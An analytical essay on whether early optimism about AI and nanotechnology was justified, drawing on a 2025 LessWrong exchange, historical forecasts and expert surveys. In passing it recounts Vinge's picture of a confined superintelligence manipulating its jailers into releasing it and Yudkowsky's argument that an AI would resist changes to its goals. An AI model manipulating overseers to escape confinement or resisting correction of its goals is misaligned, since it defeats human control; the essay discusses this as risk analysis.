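# Was early optimism about the technological future justified, or was it hope?

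## The question and what would count as an answer

Early technological optimism is the expectation, common among futurists, transhumanists and AI researchers before about 2012, that transformative technology would probably lead to a good long-run future. Transformative technology could change human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The usual candidates were advanced AI and molecular nanotechnology, which would build materials and machines atom by atom. In a good future, at a minimum, humanity or its successors survive and live well. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human mind, expected much more. From about 2012, large neural networks trained with much data and computing power began to drive AI progress, and some former optimists came to expect extinction.

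The question is whether what people knew at the time gave early optimists reason to expect the technological future to go well, or whether they only hoped it would. Whether it will go well is a separate question that nobody can settle yet.

### The exchange of 2025

The question came up in roughly this form on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk since 2009. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2025) describes how to live with the belief that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone within a decade or two. Ruby had earlier thought that engineering might defeat death and that Ruby's family might live for millennia, and gave a wedding speech in 2015 about lives without time limits. By 2025 Ruby put the chance of things going well at perhaps 3 or 5 per cent, and much of the post is about grief for the future Ruby no longer expected.

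A commenter asked whether the probability of doom had jumped within a few years, or whether extinction had been the default all along and the optimists had simply been wrong to expect that future. Ruby answered with a point about coins and probabilities. The commenter accepted it and narrowed the question to whether anyone was ever "sufficiently positively justified" in anticipating a good future, or whether people were merely uncertain and projected their hopes onto the uncertainty. Ruby thought this was a reasonable question and replied that the expectation was "justified, but not obvious".

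The commenter had a good many supporting points.

- Humans are barely intelligent enough to have industrialised, and most people cannot follow the arguments about AI risk, or disagree once they have followed them.
- Institutions learn from disasters they live through, which rules out learning from extinction, and even Covid-19 did not bring them to prepare properly for the next pandemic.
- Markets reward growth and new technology, and no mechanism of similar power rewards the prevention of extinction.
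- Freedom, democracy and economic growth become dangerous once some lines of research could kill everybody.
- Political systems have no built-in means of repair and so decay, as in the United States, where the commenter dates the last meaningful constitutional amendment to 1971.
- A history without OpenAI would have moved the date of the catastrophe by a few years and changed little else.
- Computing power was growing so steadily that forecasts placing advanced AI 50 years away never made sense.
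- The good future needs the same technology that can cause extinction.
- Humanity's survival up to now is no protection against extinction later.

Ruby conceded that this was a good case, but countered mainly that people had once seemed to have much more time to solve the technical and political problems.

### Possible, probable, default

Ruby's answer is hard to assess without knowing which belief was justified. "We can expect a good future" covers at least three claims, which need very different amounts of support.

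The weakest claim is that a good future was possible, meaning that nothing known at the time ruled it out. The argument for it is that, as Ruby points out, the laws of physics do not require people to decay and die at eighty. That is true, but it does not show how likely anyone is to live longer.

A stronger claim is that a good future was more likely than not. To hold it, an optimist must have compared the ways things could go well with the ways they could go badly and found a reason to think the good outcomes were more likely overall.

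Another claim is that a good future was the default outcome, the one that would come about if nobody made a special effort to change it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, uses "by default" in this sense, to mean "barring intervention". The strongest version of the claim is that a good future was inevitable, and some people remember feeling that it was. In the LessWrong essay *requiem for a transhuman timeline*, a transhumanist recalls a glorious future that "once felt inevitable". The transhumanist wrote this after the feeling had gone, so it is weak evidence of the probability they would have given at the time.

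An outcome can be probable without being the default. A person with type 1 diabetes will die without insulin, but will very likely live for decades because insulin exists and the person will take it. Ruby's pessimism rests partly on the belief that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, will not solve itself "by default" while the people in charge are not trying especially hard. Ruby can believe this and still think the old optimism was justified, as long as there was once reason to suppose that people would try hard and would have the time. The commenter treats probable and default as the same thing, asking whether a good future was ever "the more likely or default outcome". But even if extinction was the default, it was not necessarily likely. To show that it was likely, the commenter needs the points about institutions, markets and voters,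 which are reasons to think that the special effort was never going to come. The two therefore disagree mainly about the middle claim.

### Justified, true, hoped for

A person has positive justification for a belief about the future when they have grounds for it, meaning reasons other than wanting it to happen that make the outcome more probable. A belief that merely hasn't been disproved meets a much lower standard. In 2005 nobody could prove that advanced AI would turn out well or badly, so the lack of proof favored neither forecast.

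Justification is also different from truth, as Ruby's coin was meant to show. Someone tosses a coin and covers it. It has already landed heads or tails, but a person who has not looked should still give each side a probability of one half. In the same way, humanity could have been doomed long before anyone was justified in believing so.

The commenter was right to accept this and right to go on asking. The coin is a good defence of someone who failed to foresee doom, but not of someone who expected the opposite, because a person who has not looked at the coin has no reason to be confident of heads. The comparison has another problem, which neither of them raised. We can give heads a probability of one half because coins are nearly symmetrical and people have tossed many of them, but good and bad long-run futures have no such symmetry or record. Ignorance about the future is therefore not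 enough to justify giving a good outcome a probability of one half, let alone a higher one.

Well-grounded beliefs sometimes turn out to be false. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of it. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, between Mercury and the Sun, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for this planet, known as Vulcan, for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with the general theory of relativity. Le Verrier still had a good reason for his belief, because the same reasoning from the same laws had led to the discovery of Neptune. By contrast, a man who is certain that his lottery ticket will win has no justification, even if it does win. The early optimists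 may likewise have been justified even if the long-run future goes badly, or unjustified even if it goes well.

Pessimists have the same obligation. The commenter put the chance of extinction above 99 per cent if AI research carries on as usual. Another participant in the thread replied that even seeing the catastrophe in a crystal ball would not justify having been that confident beforehand. The commenter objected that anyone who waits to see the catastrophe will be too late to stop it. That may well be true, but it concerns when to act and doesn't show that the confidence was justified. Someone else doubted that any figure above 80 per cent was defensible for an event with no precedent and no agreed theory.

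To hope for something is to want it and think it possible, while to expect it is to think it probable. A patient with one chance in twenty of recovering can reasonably hope to recover. But if the patient turns one in twenty into three in four because recovery matters so much, that is wishful thinking, which means giving an outcome a higher probability because one wants it. Ruby refuses any comfort of the "there's a chance" sort if it would make a belief less accurate. Yet Ruby keeps working to be ready in case things turn out better than expected, and calls this "creating space for miracles". Ruby's attitude is hope in the sense used here, with hardly any expectation.

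People can slip from hope into expectation without noticing. In a footnote, Ruby suspects that many people who state a 3 per cent chance of success treat it at gut level as far higher, perhaps because most people cannot work hard on a plan they think will fail. Ruby is unsure about this and offers no data. If the suspicion is correct, a person's stated probability and working assumption can differ greatly, and old writings may record only one of them.

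None of this makes it wrong for the early optimists to have hoped, because hope required only the weakest of the claims. The charge against them has to be that they went on to call the good future probable, or the default, without further evidence.

### Judging with the benefit of hindsight

People who judge old beliefs usually know something the believers did not, which can lead to two well-known biases. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and different groups read different endings. Each group tended to rate its own ending as the more probable one, even when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result.

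Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed it in 1988. In one of their cases, a surgeon decides to operate. People rated the decision more highly when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the surgeon knew the same things in both versions.

Hindsight bias distorts judgements like the commenter's remark about 50-year forecasts, and the commenter admitted to speaking from hindsight. Ruby replied that before deep learning, people did not take it for granted that more computing power would be enough to bring more progress. Ruby could be wrong about that, but it is the right sort of reply, because what was foreseeable in 2000 or 2010 depends on the information people had then.

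Outcome bias takes an unusual form here because there is no outcome yet, only a newer forecast. Somebody who gives humanity a 5 per cent chance today may feel that events have refuted the optimists of 2005, but so far only the evidence has changed. Mood may add to this bias. Ruby observes that depression seems to push every prediction downwards, and there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't affect judgements about the past too.

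### Four tests

The four tests here combine two standard ideas from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, which has no ready-made procedure for grading old forecasts. The first three tests come from evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when it fits the evidence the person has at the time. The fourth comes from the basing relation, the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. If a juror has heard conclusive evidence but convicts because he dislikes the defendant, he has good reasons, but his belief in the defendant's guilt is not based on them.

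1. Was there a ground separate from the wish?
2. Did the ground favour good outcomes over bad ones?
3. Was it available at the time?
4. Would the belief have changed if the ground had failed?

A woman planning a garden party for Saturday expects a dry day and badly wants one. Her ground is the weather forecast, which meteorologists would have issued whether or not she was having a party, so she passes the first test. A feeling that it is bound to be fine would not pass if she has that feeling before every party. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* raises a similar worry about optimistic longtermists, who think it important to prevent extinction because they expect the far future to be good on balance. The post, which presents its thoughts as preliminary, contends that this view depends on judgement calls, and that evolutionary pressure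 towards beliefs in favour of having children may explain those calls better than good reasons do. An explanation like that does not make a belief false, but it does mean that the strength of the intuition cannot serve as the ground.

The second test has some arithmetic in it. Let the odds of a good outcome be its probability divided by the probability of a bad one. When a piece of evidence E comes in, the odds change by this rule:

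new odds = old odds × (probability of E if the outcome is good ÷ probability of E if the outcome is bad)

Suppose that half of April days are dry, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that the weather service predicts a dry day before 80 per cent of dry days and 20 per cent of wet ones. The ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so a dry forecast raises the odds to 4 to 1, and the woman should put the probability of a dry Saturday at 80 per cent. The forecast is discriminating evidence, meaning that it is more probable if the outcome is good than if it is bad. If she had relied instead on the fact that April weather is changeable, the ratio would have been 1, because that is equally true before dry and wet days, and the odds would not have changed. The commenter's point that one technology leads to both futures implies that technological progress is evidence of this second kind.

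Passing the second test does not guarantee a probability above one half. In a place where only one April day in nine is dry, the odds of a dry day are 1 to 8 before the forecast. The same forecast raises them to 1 to 2, a probability of one third. She would have real evidence for a dry day but should still hire a tent. An early optimist could likewise have had real evidence for a good future, but not enough to call it probable.

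Under the third test, if Sunday's newspaper explains how a ridge of high pressure had made rain nearly impossible, this does not help justify her belief on Friday unless she could have found it out then. For the same reason, a report explaining why rain had been certain would not make her belief less justified.

The fourth test is what she would have done if the forecast had been for rain. If she would have moved the party indoors, her belief rested on the forecast. But if she would have said that forecasters are always wrong and left the tables on the lawn, her belief rested on her wish, and the forecast played no part in it. People often have more than one ground for a belief. If she also had a reliable barometer, she might reasonably stay confident without the forecast, so a fair version of the test removes all her grounds together.

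This last test applies to people and the other three to their evidence, so the results can differ. Two optimists may have published the same prediction in the same year, with the same good argument available to both, but only one may have believed the prediction because of the argument. The test is also the hardest to apply to someone who wrote decades ago, because it concerns a situation that mostly never arose. The closest substitute is a case where one of the forecaster's reasons did fail and there is a record of what the forecaster said next.

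## What people predicted before deep learning, and on what grounds

Early writers on advanced AI predicted that machines as intelligent as people would arrive soon, and some also predicted that humanity would benefit. The mistaken dates are better remembered than the predictions of benefit. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed old AI forecasts, cites a claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But a researcher can be far too hopeful about dates without having a view on whether the machine will be good for anyone. Early optimism here means optimism about the outcome, and most people who wrote about the outcome attached conditions to their predictions.

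### Good's proviso

The British statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave a lecture at IBM called *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

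Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), seems more cheerful. It begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argues that because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that people who quote the passage usually leave out this proviso. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat thinks Good believed humanity faced problems, such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms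 race, that only better thinking could solve.

Good's opening sentence is a claim about what people need, which isn't evidence that they will get it. To expect survival, Good also needed a reason to think the machine would be docile. His argument about machines designing machines doesn't provide one, because it applies equally to docile and hostile machines.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this estimate in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but objected that Good had left out that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good later moved toward this view. His assistant of thirty years told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and in a 1998 biographical note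 Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

### Drexler, Vinge and the problem of control

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler argued that molecular nanotechnology must be possible because living cells already build things with molecular machines. He expected it to bring great material wealth and the means to repair ageing bodies. He also devoted a chapter to the dangers, including self-replicating devices that could destroy the living world and governments that might use the technology to do without their citizens. He wanted cooperating democracies to develop it first and to build automated defences, which he called active shields, before anyone could misuse it.

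Drexler had a strong reason to think molecular nanotechnology was possible, because living cells already contain working molecular machines. But that reason supports the dangerous uses as much as the good ones, and his hopes for the outcome depended on people preparing in time.

In Vinge's account, Drexler thought that rules or physical confinement would let people safely examine and use the results of machines more intelligent than themselves. Vinge rejected both safeguards. He compared a confined machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. One minute for the jailers would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that competitors would then build one without them.

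Vinge expected technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called his optimism about technology "rampant", but it was optimism about what technology could do. He thought the period afterwards could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and he suggested it might not be the most frightening, since people treat some animals in ways worse than killing them. He also described a good outcome, a universe full of "benevolent gods" who grant every safe wish, but called it a dream.

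Vinge also thought no one could prevent the change. Even if every government feared it, automation offered military and economic advantages, so a ban would only let someone else get there first. But people could influence the starting conditions. He suggested putting more work into networks and interfaces that make humans more intelligent, alongside research on AI. He compared the situation to setting off an avalanche, and admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was right.

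### The strongest optimists

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is harder to classify as optimistic or pessimistic. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling price of computers, and predicted human-level performance from a supercomputer by about 2010 and from a personal computer by about 2030. He expected intelligent machines to then displace biological humans. He welcomed this because he regarded the machines as humanity's children, and he thought people might join them by transferring their minds into computers. He was among the most confident optimists of the period if a good future requires only that humanity's successors live well, but someone who wants human beings to survive could read the book as a forecast of extinction.

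He called the result good because he thought the machines would inherit human culture. That is at least a reason separate from hoping the result would be good. But much more of his argument is about the trend in computer prices, which has no bearing on what the machines would inherit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would write *AGI Ruin* 26 years later, was a teenager when he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. It starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose that each doubling takes two years of research, and that AIs as capable as human researchers take over the work, running on the computers they improve. Two years later they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

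2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This argument implies that speed would grow without limit after four years. It assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and that nothing else, such as the time needed to build a chip factory, slows the work. Yudkowsky used the sum to show that progress could soon become impossible for humans to predict, and did not present it as a literal schedule.

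Yudkowsky also wanted it to happen as soon as possible. Human intelligence had failed to solve disease, old age, hunger and dictatorship, so he thought people's responsibility was to create something more intelligent and leave the remaining problems to it. He set no conditions on that mind's aims. Of the well-known texts, this one is the closest to unconditional optimism, although he held that nobody could know in detail what would follow. He expected a good outcome because intelligence solves problems, but an intelligent mind solves the problems it cares about, and the doubling argument doesn't show which ones those would be.

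The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the technological optimist most readers think of. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing a judge that it was human, and that by 2045 machine intelligence would have transformed human life beyond recognition. He based these predictions mainly on the long record of accelerating progress in computing and other technologies. He expected the outcome to be good because he thought people would merge with their machines, so the new intelligence would grow out of human society and reflect its values.

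Kurzweil was less certain of a good outcome than his reputation suggests. His book The Singularity Is Near (2005) has a long chapter on the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI, and he argued that people must invest heavily in defences. He admitted that no purely technical method could guarantee protection against hostile AI. That year he and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote a newspaper article criticising the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they considered a recipe for a weapon.

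### The pessimists and their numbers

Joy started from the same forecasts as Kurzweil and drew the opposite conclusion. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, 2000), he accepted that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would become extremely powerful. He feared that small groups or individuals could then do damage on a scale that had once required a state, and that self-replicating technologies might accidentally spread out of control. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous research.

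Joy also reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and that Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving, though Kurzweil added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Two years later Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, published "Existential Risks". He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and listed the misuse of nanotechnology and badly programmed superintelligence among the examples. He thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of such a disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

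These three numbers are compatible, even though they are usually taken to represent different camps. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 40 per cent could agree with all of Leslie, Bostrom and Kurzweil, though the three were not estimating exactly the same thing over the same period. So two of the best-known transhumanists publicly treated disaster as a serious possibility years before deep learning, and the more optimistic of them claimed only that success was more likely than failure.

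Yudkowsky's position had changed a great deal by 2010, when he was working at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that they did not see it as their job to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, because there would be no point in intervening if the outcome were already fixed. This is a rather weak reason not to give a forecast. A doctor can tell a patient the odds of recovery and still treat them, and the odds may well depend on the treatment.

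They expected that, if nobody intervened, a broad range of AI designs might look safe at first and then cause human extinction, because the AIs would have other uses for the energy and materials people need. But an AI with the right motives could help eradicate disease, avert nuclear war and enrich people's lives. They thought the outcome depended on Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay the same while it improves itself.

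Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that this was possible partly by comparing an AI to Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not want people to die. An AI that could foresee the effects of rewriting itself should likewise avoid changes to its goals. An AI with harmful goals would protect them for the same reason, so the argument gives grounds to expect that goals will last, but not that they will be good. Yudkowsky and colleagues recognised this, and described the real difficulty as finding an AI that prefers to be friendly among an enormous number of possible minds.

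| Text | Outcome predicted | Hedge or probability | Ground offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Machines surpass people and could save them | Only if the machine is docile; arrival by 2000 "more probable than not" | Machines can design better machines |
| Drexler, *Engines of Creation*, 1986 | Abundance and longer lives, or catastrophe | Depends on who develops nanotechnology first and on defences | Cells already use molecular machines |
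| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | Machines succeed humans, which he welcomes | Few hedges about the outcome | Cheaper computing; machines inherit human culture |
| Vinge, 1993 | The human era ends | Extinction possible; people can influence the starting conditions | Steady hardware progress; competition makes a ban futile |
| Yudkowsky, "Staring into the Singularity", 1996 | Greater intelligence solves humanity's problems | Details unknowable; no condition about the AI's aims | Ever faster doublings of computing speed |
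| Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", 2000 | Grave danger | Avoidable if people give up some research | Small groups gain the power to cause mass destruction |
| Bostrom, "Existential Risks", 2002 | Very good or disastrous | At least 25 per cent for disaster | A survey of the ways disaster could happen |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | Humans merge with machines and flourish | Needs defences; "better than even" in Joy's earlier report | Accelerating progress; merged machines reflect human values |
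| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Declined to forecast | Good if someone builds Friendly AI | Lasting goals can be good or bad |

### From a condition to a forecast

Several of these writers thought that the future would go well if people did something difficult first. Such a belief gives no overall probability until one adds an estimate of whether they will do it:

probability of a good future = (probability that the condition is met × probability of a good future if it is) + (probability that it is not met × probability of a good future if it is not)

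Suppose, for illustration, that a good future has a 90 per cent chance if someone works out how to build Friendly AI in time and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. A person who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that someone will do so should expect a good future with a probability of 74 per cent. If they think that chance is only 30 per cent, the probability falls to 34 per cent. Two people who agree on every technical question can therefore disagree about whether a good future is more likely than not, because they disagree about whether other people will do the work.

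Drexler, Good and the Singularity Institute wrote a lot about what needed to happen and very little about how likely it was. Kurzweil came closer to addressing likelihood, since he argued that defences had generally kept up with dangers. Most of the others cannot have claimed that a good future was the default, because they were asking for a special effort to bring one about. Their publications often don't show whether they thought a good future was probable.

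### What AI researchers thought

The writers above were a small and unusual group. Polls give some idea of what others in AI expected, although the early ones are rough.

The oldest survey is from 1972. Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, reported the results in *Nature* the following year, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Most thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. Respondents were also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, and about half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

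In 1972, when AI could still do very little, nearly half of respondents already saw a substantial risk of takeover or worse. Someone who called the risk negligible may have trusted the machines or may not have believed that anyone would ever build them, so the other respondents were not necessarily optimists.

The poll also asked how many years it would take to reach adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the answers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that the respondents were not especially optimistic, as time had not yet proved almost three quarters of them wrong. That would roughly match the 44 of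 62 people, or 71 per cent, who chose 50 years or more.

Researchers were also beginning to discuss the social effects. In June 1972, ten men from machine intelligence and related industries, including Michie, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to consider possible threats to humanity. They worried that city dwellers might come to depend on computer systems that nobody could fully understand or control, and suggested auditing computer programs as one remedy. They also hoped that intelligent factories could bring back the variety of hand-made goods. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked AI experts when various products would arrive and whether they were desirable, but considered machines still remote from human thought.

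Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI for the next three decades, so nobody can now check how far AI researchers of the time agreed with Drexler, Moravec and Vinge, who were all writing in that period. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI research had begun, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never.

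### The polls of 2011 to 2013

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that Bostrom directed, held a conference on machine intelligence and polled the participants. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 per cent. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2028, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2150. The middle half of respondents put the 50 per cent date between 2040 and 2080.

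The participants also divided 100 per cent among five possible consequences, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The two extremes received more weight than the middle. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, rather than splitting into optimists and pessimists. Respondents who expected AI later also tended to expect more neutral effects.

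That pattern fits the texts rather well. Someone who believes AI will be enormously powerful but doesn't know whether people will be able to control it should give little probability to middling outcomes. But the poll is weak evidence about anyone who was not there, and the people who ran it advised taking it with a large grain of salt. In a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), Sandberg added that people who answer such surveys seem to have fairly similar mental models.

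Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey between November 2012 and May 2013, just as deep learning was taking off, and received 170 replies from about 550 people in four groups:

- 43 of 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 72 of 111 participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities
- 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
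- 29 of the 100 most cited living authors in AI

Respondents answered the question "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" They had to assume that a machine would at some point be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives the average probability for each outcome, in per cent.

| Group | Extremely good | Good overall | Roughly neutral | Bad overall | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
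|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Philosophy and theory | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek association | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most cited | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All respondents | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

On average, respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 31 per cent, the source of the often repeated "one in three", and the two good outcomes 52 per cent. That makes a good outcome slightly more likely than not, which is the middle claim from the LessWrong exchange and far from the claim that it was inevitable. These figures are averages of people's probabilities, so they do not mean that 52 per cent of respondents were optimists.

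People at the AGI conferences, where most participants did technical work towards general AI, gave higher probabilities than the most cited authors to both "extremely good" outcomes and existential catastrophe. They put catastrophe at 24 per cent, three times the figure from the most cited authors, who gave the two bad outcomes only 21 per cent together. One of the two Oxford meetings was about the impacts and risks of AGI, which may have attracted worried people. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies.

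The median respondent gave such a machine a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The dates for the most cited authors were 2024, 2050 and 2070. About 4 per cent of respondents answered "never" when asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent. The median respondent thought there was a 10 per cent chance that other machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of the first machine's arrival, and a 75 per cent chance that they would do so within thirty.

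Sceptics may have been less likely to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and persuaded three to answer. Those three did not expect AI noticeably later than the other respondents did, but three people are too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented.

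### Comparison with later surveys

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine learning researchers answered almost the same question about outcomes, and the median researcher gave "extremely bad" a probability of 5 per cent. The 18 per cent from 2012–13 was a mean, which a few very high estimates can raise a long way while hardly moving the median, so the lower figure does not show that researchers had become more relaxed.

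Grace and a larger team asked again in late 2023, and 2,778 AI researchers answered. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was again 5 per cent. The mean was 9 per cent, close to the 8 per cent that the most cited authors had given a decade earlier. About two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The samples and definitions differ, so the match may be partly luck, and the 2023 answers are now three years old. Still, these surveys show no sign of the collapse in confidence that Ruby described. Ruby and other former optimists may have changed their minds while most researchers stayed roughly where they were.

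Answers about dates depend heavily on how surveyors ask the question. In 2016 the median researcher gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 40 years. When AI Impacts asked other researchers about a series of occupations and then about all occupations, the answer was 90 years, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The questions about good and bad outcomes are at least as vague, so a difference of a few points between surveys probably means nothing.

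### How common unconditional optimism was

Few of the well-known authors were unconditionally optimistic. The young Yudkowsky came close, and so did Moravec if one accepts his standard for a good future. Kurzweil expected things to go well but thought they might not. Max More, who led the Extropian movement of transhumanists, recommended a "dynamic optimism" that was more an attitude to life than a forecast. Paul Christiano's more careful argument for expecting a good future did not appear until 2013.

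Ordinary enthusiasts may have been more confident, since people chatting on a mailing list have less reason to hedge than authors who want scientists to take them seriously. The transhumanist who remembers a future that "once felt inevitable" was probably not alone, but nobody polled enthusiasts, so there is no good way to tell how many felt the same. The omission of Good's proviso suggests how such confidence could spread, since a reader who saw his famous sentence without its second half would have mistaken a conditional claim for a promise.

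The commenter's charge that people projected their hopes onto an uncertain future is most plausible for readers of this kind. The charge against the writers has to be narrower, since most of them named the dangers and some named the work that would have to come first. But a critic can fairly ask why anyone thought people would do that work.

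## The case from past progress

People have often done difficult and necessary work in the past, which is one reason to expect them to do it again. After cholera killed thousands of Londoners, the city built sewers. When India ran short of food in the 1960s, farmers planted new kinds of wheat that yielded far more grain. Many optimists reasoned that technology had brought problems and then solutions for two hundred years, and had left people much better off, so this pattern would probably continue.

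The American economist Julian Simon gave one of the fullest versions of this argument. In *Does Doom Loom?*, a 1984 essay in *Reason* magazine, he admitted that nobody could prove by logic that history was not at a turning point. But he thought experience was "a powerful guide to the future" unless there was a strong theoretical reason to expect a change. *We've always had it so good*, a Times Higher Education review of a book he edited, quotes his forecast that material life would keep improving "for most people, in most countries, most of the time, indefinitely".

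The science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle had argued in *A Step Farther Out* (1979), which Yudkowsky read as a child, that energy and minerals from space would let humanity escape the shortages that others were predicting. More recently, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that more technology can solve any material problem, including the ones technology causes. These writers differ in tone and detail, but they rely on much the same premises:

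1. Technology has improved human life on balance.
2. Most alarms about it have turned out to be false.
3. Future technologies will resemble past ones in the ways that matter.
4. When a technology does harm, people will be able to correct it.

If all four are true, future technology will probably improve human life too. Anyone can check the first two against history, but the other two are about the future.

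In *Resources and Population* (1996), Simon explained why he expected the trend to continue. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so more people look for new supplies and substitutes. Most of them fail, but a few succeed, and people end up better off than if the shortage had never happened. Telephone companies, for example, once needed huge amounts of copper wire, and now send far more calls through glass fibre. This process needs only people who want to make money or solve a problem, so Simon was one of the few optimists with an argument that a good future was the default.

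### Two centuries of improvement

The evidence for the first premise is very strong. Historical estimates suggest that about 43 per cent of children born in 1800 died before age five. By 1950 the figure was a little over 20 per cent, and by 2010 about 5 per cent. Life expectancy at birth rose from around 30 years in 1800 to about 70 in 2010. The economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson estimated that 84 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and 24 per cent in 1992.

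The oldest figures are rough, because few countries kept good records in 1800. But even if the estimate for child deaths is off by ten percentage points, the improvement is enormous. It also continued after two world wars that killed tens of millions of people. Technology deserves only part of the credit, because although vaccines had to be invented first, governments also had to pay for vaccination and clean water.

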